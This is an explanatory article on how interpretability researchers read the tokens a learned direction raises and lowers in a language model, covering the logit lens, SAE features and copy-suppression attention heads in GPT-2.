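# What a learned direction suppresses in a language model, and when that is informative

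## How a direction changes a model's predictions

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The network learns the long series of calculations behind these probabilities from data, so nobody has written them down. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reconstruct them. Its researchers usually split a model into parts, such as single neurons, attention heads or features that a second network has learned to pick out, and describe each part by the tokens it makes more likely. Many of their tools also list the tokens that the part makes less likely. This second list often lacks the obvious theme that the first often has, and researchers disagree about whether it can teach them anything about the model's computation. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "raises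 these tokens" and "lowers all the others" are arithmetically the same claim.

### From a running sum to probabilities

At each position in the text the model holds one vector, the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token at that position. Every layer then computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as simply the sum of that first code and everything the layers have added since:

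x = x₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

Layers cannot overwrite the stream, only add to it, so to remove something an earlier layer added, a later one has to add its negative. The largest version of GPT-2, a heavily studied OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers, a stream of 1,600 numbers, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

After the last layer the model multiplies x by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one row uₜ for each token t. This gives each token a score, its logit:

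ℓₜ = uₜ · x

The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₜ = exp(ℓₜ) / Σₛ exp(ℓₛ)

Since x is a sum, each logit is also a sum, and we can calculate how much each part of the model contributed to it. The result is slightly approximate because most models rescale the stream just before the unembedding, and researchers usually treat the scaling factor as a constant even though it depends on the whole stream.

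### Neurons, heads and features

A direction is a vector in the model's activation space, and several kinds of component add one to the stream. The simplest is a neuron, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines as a pair of weight vectors. The "key" vector k determines how strongly the neuron fires for an input x, s = σ(x · k), where σ is a fixed non-linear function. The neuron then adds s · v to the stream, where the strength s varies from text to text and the "value" vector v stays the same.

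An attention head has no single output direction. It copies information from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, passes it through its own matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. That result can point anywhere within a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so researchers examine either the head's output on a particular text or the matrix as a whole.

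Neurons have a drawback as units of analysis, which is that many of them respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is a second, separate network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a large stock of features, under a penalty that keeps most of them switched off at any moment:

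x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, is how active the feature is. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Other SAEs work on the residual stream. For those, x is the residual stream vector, and one can compare dᵢ directly with the unembedding.

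The SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, without information about which tokens the model goes on to predict. So if a feature that fires on Arabic text also makes Arabic tokens more likely, that agreement is evidence about the model. The same test applies to the tokens a feature makes less likely.

### Reading a direction off the vocabulary

To find out which tokens a direction favours, one treats it as if it were the final stream and multiplies it by the unembedding:

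effect on token t = uₜ · d

Adding *a* times *d* to the final stream changes the logit of *t* by *a* times this number, again with the rescaling held fixed. This method is called vocabulary projection. nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020) introduced it as the "logit lens" and applied it to whole hidden states, multiplying the stream after each of GPT-2's layers by a matrix meant only for the last. The resulting predictions mostly made sense, with rough guesses in the middle layers and better ones later. Given "We train GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers favoured "oreceptor" and the later ones favoured "oregressive". nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" as a caution, because activations probably hold other information that can't be read in terms of tokens. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024)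 describes how researchers later applied the projection to the separate outputs of attention layers and feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons.

For a single direction, the output is a number for each of tens of thousands of tokens, and nobody reads them all. Tools sort them and print the two ends. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts pages for SAE features, shows ten "positive logits" and ten "negative logits" on each page, next to an automatically written label. One feature from the middle of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has the label "negations and expressions of disagreement", and its lists begin like this:

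| Most raised | Effect | Most lowered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nevertheless | 0.22 | itas | −0.16 |
| nonetheless | 0.21 | sice | −0.15 |
| also | 0.20 | ulumi | −0.14 |
| 还是 ("still") | 0.17 | vice | −0.14 |
| etheless | 0.17 | urst | −0.14 |

The entries on the left share a theme, even across languages, while those on the right are fragments with values that are not much smaller. Pages for newer models look similar. For example, a feature of Google's Gemma 3 27B raises "motorsport", "powertrain" and "refinery" and lowers "vät", "äm" and "Lawn", although Neuronpedia prints the negative values there without their minus signs.

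### Why every direction lowers something

Softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential and their sum by exp(c), so the probabilities do not change.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, and gives each a probability of 0.25. One direction adds 3 to the logit of A only, and another subtracts 3 from the logits of B, C and D only.

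| Token | Before | "Raises A" | "Lowers the rest" | After, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | +3 | 0 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | −3 | 0.043 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | −3 | 0.043 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | −3 | 0.043 |

The two columns of effects differ by 3 in every row, so no experiment on the model's output could distinguish them. "Promotes A" and "suppresses everything except A" therefore describe the same effect.

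Researchers have to fix the constant by convention before they can compare directions. They usually centre the unembedding, which means subtracting the average row ū from every row. *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, a documentation page for the widely used TransformerLens software library, explains that centring leaves the probabilities unchanged and stops people from being misled by components that just add the same amount to every logit. After centring, both columns in the table become (+2.25, −0.75, −0.75, −0.75).

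Centring also has a consequence for negative lists. The effects of any direction now add up to zero:

Σₜ (uₜ − ū) · d = 0

So if a direction raises some tokens, it must lower others, unless it moves all tokens equally and therefore has no effect on the predictions. Every other direction has a negative list, so the existence of one is not evidence of what the direction is for. The unavoidable decreases can be tiny. For example, a direction that raised one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens by 3 and left the rest unchanged would have a centred effect of about −0.00006 on each of the others. Effects like the −0.16 for "itas" are clearly not of this kind, but this comparison doesn't show how much of their size would also appear in a meaningless direction.

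Bricken and colleagues fix the constant differently, by setting each feature's median effect to zero. This puts half the vocabulary at or below zero by construction, and it turns both columns of the table into (+3, 0, 0, 0). Some tools don't fix the constant, such as version 3.0 of TransformerLens, which keeps a model's raw weights by default, whereas the older interface centred them. These choices change the printed values, including whether they are negative, but not the order of the tokens, so the same ten are at the bottom under every convention.

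The values in a vocabulary projection also call for caution because the projection has no context and weights all tokens alike. Most tokens are implausible in any given context, and lowering the logit of such a token hardly matters. Subtracting 3 from the logit of a token with a probability of 0.4 lowers that probability to about 0.03. If the token's probability is one in a million, the same subtraction frees at most a millionth for the rest of the vocabulary. Differences between likely tokens matter more. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example "She poured the milk into the ___", where "cup" and "glass" may both be likely. Raising both equally doesn't change the choice between them, while a much smaller change in their difference can reverse it. For small changes, Xu measures the shift in the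 prediction as half the variance of the logit effects, with each token weighted by its probability. If the model splits its prediction evenly between the two words, raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a shift of ε²/2. The same change to two improbable tokens gives a shift of almost zero.

### The shape of the effects

The same change in predictions can be described as promotion or suppression, but the distribution of effects over the whole vocabulary can make one description more concise. In the four-token case, "raises A" is the natural description because the effect on A differs from the effects on the other three tokens, which are similar. If the effects were (−3, 0, 0, 0), the natural description would be "lowers A", even though "raises B, C and D" would be equally true.

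Skewness and kurtosis describe how a direction's effects are distributed across tokens. Write eₜ for the effect on token t, m for the mean effect and s for the standard deviation. Skewness is the average of ((eₜ − m)/s)³, and kurtosis is the average of ((eₜ − m)/s)⁴. Cubing preserves the sign of each deviation, so skewness shows which side has the longer tail. Kurtosis measures how heavy both tails are together, because the fourth power removes the sign and gives great weight to extreme values. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

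Three pictures are worth keeping in mind:

- One far right tail: most tokens sit in a heap and a few lie far above it. Skewness is positive, and "promotes these few" is the short description.
- One far left tail: a few tokens lie far below the heap. Skewness is negative, and "suppresses these few" is shorter.
- Two humps: the direction divides the vocabulary into two large groups. If they are equal in size, skewness is near zero, kurtosis is low (exactly 1 if each hump is a single spike), and neither wording is better than the other.

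The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied belongs to the first type. Its histogram has a large peak at zero and a much smaller one far to the right, made up of Arabic characters and the byte fragments that help to spell them. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and colleagues (2024) computed the statistics for features from layer 8 of GPT-2's smallest version and found all three shapes. Most features had a roughly normal distribution with some outliers, which were often a group of related tokens that the feature raised. Two-humped features typically separated tokens by whether they begin with a space or a capital letter. The features they labelled "suppression features" had negative skewness but low kurtosis, so their distributions are better described as lopsided than as having a few tokens far out on the left. Bloom and colleagues were unsure where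 these features end and the two-humped ones begin, and they did not count how many features fall into each class.

### Direct and total effects

Everything so far concerns the direct effect, which is what a component does to the logits through the residual stream alone. Later layers also read what the component wrote, and they may strengthen it, cancel it or use it for something else. The total effect is the change in the output when someone alters the component and lets the later layers respond. A token at the top of the negative list can still become more likely when the feature is active, if a later layer responds strongly enough.

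Researchers measure total effects by intervening. Ablation means removing a component's output or replacing it with an average. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues did something close to each with the Arabic feature. When they set its activity to zero, predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. In the examples they display, the only tokens the feature had been making less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. When they gave the model the prefix "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" and fixed the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script instead of counting.

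The agreement between the projection and the interventions here offers only limited reassurance, because the model had one layer and only rescaling and the unembedding followed the feature. Even so, Bricken and colleagues list ways the projection could have overstated the feature's role: its activations might be too small to matter, or it might fire only where other features have already made the same tokens very unlikely. In deeper models, the projection can differ more from the feature's actual effect. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, proposes a "Jacobian lens" to narrow this gap. The method multiplies a vector by a matrix before applying the unembedding. The matrix records how the final stream responds to a small change at the layer in question, averaged over many texts and over present and later positions. Because it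 averages responses to small changes, the method still doesn't measure the total effect on a given text.

Later layers also make it necessary to distinguish suppression from inhibition. Suppression here means lowering the logits of particular tokens relative to the rest, and inhibition means one internal component reducing the activity of another. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clear example of each in a one-layer model, analyzed with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. One feature, active on Chinese text, suppresses Latin-script tokens such as " European" and " fran". Another fires on line breaks in computer code. Its strongest negative input weights come from other whitespace tokens, which inhibit the feature by raising the amount of input from attention it needs to fire.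 This inhibition would not appear in the feature's negative list, because the list describes only the feature's output, not what activates it.

Researchers have interpreted the negative side of a direction in four ways. The most sceptical interpretation is that the most-lowered tokens are mostly noise, and fall at the bottom of a very long ranking by accident. The second is that suppression is a distinct mechanism, and that some heads and neurons specialise in lowering particular tokens. The third is that the negative side represents the opposite concept, so a direction that raises words for men would lower words for women because it encodes the contrast. The fourth is that negative effects are clean-up or compensation, in which one component removes or offsets what others wrote. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues suspected this of some neurons and heads that write out the negative of what they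 read.

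## The case that the most-lowered tokens are mostly noise

A vocabulary projection ranks tens of thousands of tokens, so ten of them have to come last even if the direction has nothing to do with them. The sceptical view is that negative lists usually consist of such unrelated tokens. On this view, training produces directions that raise the tokens likely to come next, most other tokens scatter around zero, and the tools print whichever ones happen to score lowest. Most of the support comes from a 2022 study of neurons, which concluded that layers build predictions by promoting tokens, and a 2024 study of SAE features, which found that negative lists rarely have a theme.

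### Reading the top thirty tokens

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wanted to know what feed-forward layers contribute to a prediction. Projecting a whole layer's output onto the vocabulary gave results that were hard to read, so they split the output into one piece per neuron:

o = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ

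A neuron with output direction vᵢ and strength mᵢ on the current text adds mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. This multiplies the exponentiated logit of token t by exp(mᵢ uₜ · vᵢ), where uₜ is the token's unembedding vector. Each neuron therefore has a single ranking of the vocabulary, and the text determines how strongly it applies.

The text can also reverse the ranking. GPT-2's activation function sometimes makes mᵢ slightly negative, and the neuron then raises the tokens at the bottom of its list and lowers those at the top. Geva and colleagues found pieces with negative mᵢ among the ten largest in a layer. This doesn't happen with SAE features, because their activity is never negative.

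To see whether the rankings meant anything, the team randomly chose ten neurons from every layer of two models, 280 in all. One model was the 12-layer GPT-2. The other, which they called WikiLM, had 16 layers and a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words, and was trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students in language processing read each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens and looked for patterns that covered at least four of them. One GPT-2 neuron, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" near the top. The students did the same for ten random vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real vectors.

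| Top-30 tokens that fit a pattern | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real neurons | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |

The gap is good evidence that the top of the list reflects something the model learned. But the figures for random vectors also show how easily people find patterns in lists that have none. In WikiLM's random vectors, the students found no patterns of meaning or grammar, only names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, they marked 4% of the random vectors' tokens as related in meaning, against 24.9% for real neurons. A handful of related words at the bottom of a list is therefore weak evidence unless a random direction would rarely produce them.

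However, the students read only the top of each ranking. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, pointed out that earlier work had interpreted neurons only by the tokens they promote. They read the bottom as well and found many neurons that lower the very words that activate them. The 2022 experiment could have tested the sceptical view directly, with little extra work, by having the students also read the bottom 30 tokens of the real neurons. Those results could have been compared with the 22.7% and 16% already measured for random vectors. Flipping the sign of a random vector gives another random vector, so as long as the average weight is near zero, these figures are also fair estimates of what people would find in the bottom 30 tokens of a meaningless direction.

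### Promotion against elimination

A second experiment in the same paper did measure decreases. Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 passages through WikiLM and a larger, 24-layer GPT-2, and applied the unembedding before and after each feed-forward layer to see which token was in the lead. They then looked at two kinds of event:

- **Saturation:** the model's eventual prediction moves into first place and stays there until the last layer. "Dog" might go from third to first.
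- **Elimination:** out of all the layers' updates, this is the one that drops the leading token furthest down the ranking. "Cow" might go from first to fifth.

For each event they picked the ten neurons that wrote the most to the stream, measured by |mᵢ| times the length of vᵢ. They recorded each neuron's score for token t, mᵢ uₜ · vᵢ, then took the highest, mean and lowest of the ten scores and averaged each over all events.

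| Model and event | Events | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, saturation | 1,579 | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, elimination | 1,996 | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, saturation | 1,184 | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, elimination | 1,909 | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

The tokens that lost first place had a mean score close to zero, with highs and lows of about the same size. Their scores should have been clearly negative if layers removed candidates by pushing them down. The tokens that took first place had highs much larger in size than their lows, at least in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers work by promoting tokens, and that a token loses first place because a few strong neurons push another token past it. If that is right, the tokens at the bottom of a neuron's list have little to do with how the model arrives at its answer.

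If models work by promotion, raising harmless words should make them less toxic, even without lowering any toxic words directly. To test this, the team chose ten neurons whose top tokens included words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed the activity of each at 3. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. A filter that banned particular words reduced it only to 46.9%. Fixing the neurons also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts) rising from 21.7 to 25.3. The top tokens were therefore a good enough guide for choosing neurons. But the result doesn't show whether the neurons worked by promotion or suppression, because raising the harmless words also makes the toxic ones less likely.

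The elimination result has a similar problem with its zero point. If a layer gives token t the score sₜ, the token's probability changes by this factor:

exp(sₜ) / Σᵣ pᵣ exp(sᵣ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and pᵣ is the probability of token r beforehand. A token gains probability only if exp(sₜ) is above the weighted average in the denominator, so a token that scores 0.1 loses probability when its main competitors score 1. The published scores are uncentred products. If the ten neurons tend to raise all logits by a common amount, the tokens in the elimination events were below average, and an analyst who centred the unembedding might have described them as suppressed. The difference between the two kinds of event in GPT-2 is harder to explain this way, but the claim that eliminated tokens are "not pushed down" depends on which score is treated as zero.

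It also depends on ten neurons out of 4,096, which typically accounted for about 5% of everything the layer's neurons wrote, and for over 10% in some layers. Geva and colleagues also checked ten random neurons and found much smaller scores, with a mean below 0.01 in GPT-2's elimination events. But a weak push from thousands of neurons could remove a token without showing up in the test. A mean of −0.002, for example, would fit the entry for random neurons, and over the other 4,086 neurons it would add up to about −8, more than twice the lowest single score in the elimination row.

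The same paper reports an exception in the last few layers, where dominant neurons gave the leading token strongly negative scores. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) later identified individual neurons that lower a coherent group of tokens.

### Features with a theme on one side

The second study is closer to what people see on a feature's Neuronpedia page. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin illustrate the usual bell-shaped distribution with feature 6649 of GPT-2 Small. The tokens on its positive list relate to statistics, but they found no theme in its negative list. They describe this as common and add that both lists are rarely interpretable together.

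The table below gives examples from the Neuronpedia pages for related features. The first two rows are typical, and the third is an exception that Bloom and Lin discuss.

| Feature of GPT-2 Small | Among the most raised | Among the most lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, closing brackets | "})" 1.15, "}}}" 1.12, "}" 1.11 | "nesday" −0.79, "cffff" −0.70, "LLP" −0.68 |
| Layer 9, negation | "necessarily" 1.22, "indicative" 1.12, "conducive" 1.03 | "ugh" −0.74, "inks" −0.71, "kamp" −0.70 |
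| Layer 8, feature 2896 | "Mr" 0.93, "businessman" 0.90, "Theodore" 0.88 | "womb" −0.78, "girls" −0.77, "sisters" −0.75 |

The negation feature raises words that often follow "not", as in "not necessarily" or "not conducive". The lowered tokens "ugh", "inks" and "kamp" have no comparable connection. In both typical rows, the raised tokens also lie further from zero than the lowered ones, as one would expect if the feature raises a specific group of tokens and the most-lowered tokens are just the low end of the distribution of all the others.

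For feature 2896, however, the most-lowered tokens are more informative than the automatic labels. Bloom and Lin think it often fires on punctuation after a male pronoun such as "he" or "his". It raises men's names and titles and lowers words for women. Only one of the ten most-lowered tokens, "redients", is obviously unrelated. The feature's two automatic labels on Neuronpedia are about current events and punctuation, and neither refers to gender.

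The exception also shows that sorting the meaningful lists from the rest automatically would be hard. The effect on "womb" (−0.78) is almost the same as the effect on "nesday" in the bracket feature (−0.79), which comes from the same SAE, so a cut-off based on size would keep both or drop both. Skewness doesn't help either. Bloom and Lin used negative skew to look for suppression, and they note that feature 2896 has none.

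Irrelevant tokens can reach the ends of a list in at least two known ways. First, a projection is a dot product, so its size depends on the length of a token's row in the unembedding as well as on how closely the row aligns with the direction. In *Contrastive Projection* (2026), for example, "fried" ranked first on the positive side for a direction in Microsoft's small model Phi-2, although its alignment with the direction was no better than chance could produce. Second, some tokens are so rare in training that their rows are poorly trained and extreme in length. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) had to exclude such "glitch tokens" because their search for meaningful directions kept settling on them. Either effect could put the same odd fragments at the bottom of many lists.

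Still, "rare" is Bloom and Lin's impression from browsing features. They didn't count how many negative lists were readable, and they looked closely at only one layer of one small model. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so a feature that simply records the current word can appear to promote that word. Bloom and Lin suspected something like this in feature 18206, which raises girls' names but fires most strongly on the second half of names the tokenizer has split, such as "ole" in "Carole".

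Researchers interpret these lists differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), which cites Bloom and Lin for the method, treats a feature's 20 highest tokens as a faithful explanation of its role and does not use the lowest ones. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on stopping models from reproducing copyrighted text, interprets the negative logits on Neuronpedia as the concepts that a feature inhibits. If the most-lowered tokens are mostly noise, *SCOPE*'s interpretation will often assign meaning to fragments like "kamp".

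### Testing whole groups of tokens

Ten tokens are a tiny fraction of the 50,257-token vocabulary, and Bloom and Lin wanted a method that used the rest. They first sorted features by the shape of their distributions, taking most of the class names from earlier work on neurons. They gave no exact thresholds for the classes.

| Class | Shape of the effects | What the features seem to do |
|---|---|---|
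| Local context | High kurtosis, usually a small standard deviation | Raise a few specific tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skewness, standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.07 | Raise a larger group, such as digits or verbs of one form |
| Partition | Larger standard deviation, some right skew, low kurtosis | Separate tokens by a leading space or capital letter |
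| Suppression | Negative skew, low kurtosis | Lower a set of tokens, possibly as a more specific kind of partition |

They then adapted a test from biology called gene set enrichment analysis, which checks whether a known group of genes sits unusually high or low in a ranking. They replaced the ranked genes with a feature's ranking of all tokens, and the gene group with a set such as "all tokens made of digits". The test goes down the ranking and keeps a running sum, adding at every member of the set and subtracting at every other token.

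A small example shows why this works for both ends of the ranking. Suppose there are six tokens and two belong to the set. In the simplest version of the method, each member adds 1/2 to a running sum and each non-member subtracts 1/4. If the two members are at the top, the sum rises to 1 before returning to zero. If they are at the bottom, it falls to −1 before returning to zero. If they are in second and fifth place, it stays within 0.25 of zero. On a full vocabulary, the same calculation can detect a group that a feature lowers slightly as a whole, even if none of the group's members is among the bottom ten tokens.

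Bloom and Lin's results suggest that short lists can mislead even for the tokens a feature raises most. The top ten tokens of feature 89 looked like pairs of capital letters after a space, but the test indicated that the feature raises all-capitals tokens in general. Feature 5382 had the highest score of all, for verbs ending in "-ing". The automatic grammar tagger that produced the set for that test had wrongly included "Viking", "Ring" and "String", and those were the members that the feature did not raise.

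The test can only find groups that someone thought of in advance. The sets also overlap. For example, feature 18006 scored well for both past participles and past-tense verbs, which share many words. Bloom and Lin did not compute p-values, which they considered too much rigour for an exploratory post. Without them, there is no way to tell whether a score is higher than a random direction would get, or to correct for the thousands of feature-and-set pairs they compared. Some sets also scored higher than others across features.

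The comparison covered only the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, about a fifth of the total, to keep the plots manageable. This selection left out features with a long left tail, which are the most likely to lower a distinct group of tokens, so the results can't be used to estimate how often suppression is coherent.

### Lists that only look unreadable

A list of most-lowered tokens can look like noise to a reader who is looking for a topic, even when it has a pattern. One feature that Bloom and Lin classed as a partition has " favor" and " lab" at the bottom of its Neuronpedia page, at −0.82 and −0.81. The two words share no subject, but both begin with a space, and the feature's entry in Bloom and Lin's collection is '" token" vs "Token"'.

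The students in the 2022 study had similar trouble with positive lists. They needed 8.5 minutes per neuron on average, and some patterns took unusual knowledge to recognize, such as a list of European villages near rivers. Geva and colleagues therefore thought their percentages were underestimates. People who glance at ten word fragments on a web page will miss more patterns than the students did.

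A direction may be meaningful even if its effects on the vocabulary form a bell curve. Avrahamy and colleagues do treat this shape as the least interesting, with some justification. Neurons that other researchers had already tied to a single concept had unusually high kurtosis, and the median one was at the 90th percentile of its layer in Llama 2 7B and the 95th in OLMo 7B. But they argue that a neuron with low kurtosis may be several concepts added together. Their method starts from a neuron's weights and searches nearby for directions whose effects on the vocabulary have heavier tails. It found many such directions per neuron in randomly chosen neurons from two newer models. When they removed one of these directions from a neuron's output weights and had the model describe the remaining vector, the tokens belonging to that direction became 87–90% less frequent. Removing a different direction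 from the same neuron made them slightly more frequent. If a neuron mixes several concepts, its ten lowest tokens may come from several groups that would each make sense separately. However, Avrahamy and colleagues described each direction using the 50 highest tokens of its projection and the texts that activated it most, not its lowest tokens, so it remains open whether the lowest tokens become readable too.

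The projection may also be at fault, because it ignores what later layers do with a feature. *Query Lens*, a 2026 paper, accounts for some of those later effects and finds coherent groups of tokens for features that look meaningless under the ordinary logit lens.

Finally, both studies cover only part of a model. Bloom and Lin examined features of the residual stream, which combine the outputs of many components, and Geva and colleagues examined the largest neurons in feed-forward layers. Attention heads also write to the residual stream, but Geva and colleagues left them for future work. A head that lowers a particular token in the right context would not have appeared in either study.

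## Attention heads that lower the score of a token

The best evidence that suppression can be a mechanism in its own right comes from a few attention heads. Researchers first noticed these heads because they seemed to hurt performance, consistently lowering the logit of the correct answer on a few narrow tasks.

### Heads that push against the right answer

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56.

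To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output, one at a time, with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect the logits only through paths that bypass other attention heads. Replacing any of three heads sharply shrank the gap between the names, as one would expect of heads that supply the answer. These "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Replacing either head 7 of layer 10 or head 10 of layer 11 (both counts start at zero) widened the gap. These two heads had been reducing the right name's advantage, so the team named them "negative name mover" heads.

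These two heads are name movers with the sign reversed. The team took the residual stream at the position of a name, passed it through a head's output matrix and then the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was in more than 95% of cases for every name mover, against less than 20% for an average head. When the team flipped the sign of the output matrix, the name was in the top five in 98% of cases for the negative name movers and 12% for an average head. A negative head that attends to "Mary" therefore lowers the logit of "Mary" about as reliably as a name mover raises it.

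*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a study of 34 language models, had already reported similar behavior. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the head attends to "Potter" and raises its logit. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the right earlier position but lowered the logit of the token there. The paper lists these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads among its unexplained curiosities. Later work calls them anti-induction heads.

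Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, so a head that reliably lowers the right answer's score needs explaining. Wang and colleagues speculated that negative heads help the model hedge. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Suppose a model must choose between two names. Moving from 99.9% confidence to 95% raises the loss by about 0.05 when the model is right and lowers it by about 3.9 when it is wrong, so hedging reduces the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 1.3% of the time. This explanation leaves open which tokens a negative head should lower and how it would find them.

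### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

The answer for one of the two heads came from McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, who looked at what head 7 of layer 10 does in ordinary web text. They call the head L10H7, and their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and war". At the word "and", the model has to predict "war", and three things happen:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
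2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to the place where "love" appeared.
3. The head writes a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

When L10H7 lowers the probability of "love", the other candidates, including "war", become more likely. The head only has to detect a word that the model is about to repeat and make the repetition less likely, which requires no information about the saying.

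This also explains the odd behaviour on narrow tasks. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers copy "Mary" from earlier in the text, and L10H7 lowers the score of "Mary" as it would for any other copied word, even though "Mary" is correct here. The reduction is too small to change the model's first choice. The tests for induction use repeated sequences of random tokens, so copying is again always correct and a head that opposes it always looks harmful. Of all the heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 scored highest on both copy suppression in the naming task and anti-induction on random tokens. In several other models, the two scores were strongly correlated among heads that scored positively on both. This makes a shared mechanism likely, though the correlation leaves out heads that scored positively on only one test.

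McDougall and colleagues also checked how often the three steps occur together in real text. They sampled from the 5% of next-token predictions that L10H7 improved the most, which account for half of the head's total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if one of the ten most likely tokens just before the head, according to the logit lens, appeared earlier in the text, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Eighty percent of the sampled cases met all three conditions. In one, the text read "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" and the next word was "passwords". "Adobe" was among the likely predictions before the head, and the head made it less likely.

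The sample contains only cases where the head helped a great deal, so the 80% is weak evidence about the remaining text. The head's average benefit is also small. In the 2024 version of *Copy Suppression*, removing the head's direct effect raises the model's average loss by about 0.01, from a little over 3.03.

### Two tests on the weights

Examples from text can't show how a head would treat words that don't appear in them, so McDougall and colleagues also examined the head's weights, which let them test every token in the vocabulary. A head's output-value matrix, W_OV, determines what it writes after attending to a token, and its query-key matrix, W_QK, determines where it attends.

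The first test multiplies three matrices:

W_U · W_OV · E

W_U is the unembedding, and E contains a vector representing each token as it appears in the text. For E, the team used the output of GPT-2's first feed-forward layer instead of the raw embedding, because later layers seem to rely more on that output. Deleting the raw embedding from the residual stream after that layer lowered the model's loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

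The result is a table with 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns. The column for "love" contains the effect on every logit when the head attends only to "love". Each column is a complete vocabulary projection, with its own positive and negative lists. If L10H7 suppresses whatever it attends to, each token should be near the bottom of its own column. For 84.70% of tokens, the token was among the ten lowest in its column, compared with about 0.02% expected if the head's output were unrelated to the attended token. For 98.86% of tokens, it was in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

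These negative lists have a clear meaning. Unlike the lists on a feature's Neuronpedia page, they change with the text, because L10H7 applies a rule to the text instead of lowering the scores of a fixed set of tokens. A single list for the head, averaged over many texts, could easily look like unrelated words.

The pattern holds in real text too. When L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most lowered 78.24% of the time. In about 90% of the cases where it was among the ten but not the most lowered, the most lowered token was closely related to it. For example, the head attended to "prisons" and lowered "prison" most, or attended to "Wrap" and lowered " wrapping" most. This is partly because similar words have similar unembedding vectors, but according to McDougall and colleagues, that doesn't fully explain it.

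The second test is about attention:

W_U · W_QK · E

In this matrix, each row represents a token that the model is predicting, each column a token that might be in the text, and each entry is an attention score. If L10H7 attends to the word that the model is about to repeat, the highest score in the row for "love" should be in the column for "love". The highest score was in the matching column for 95.72% of tokens.

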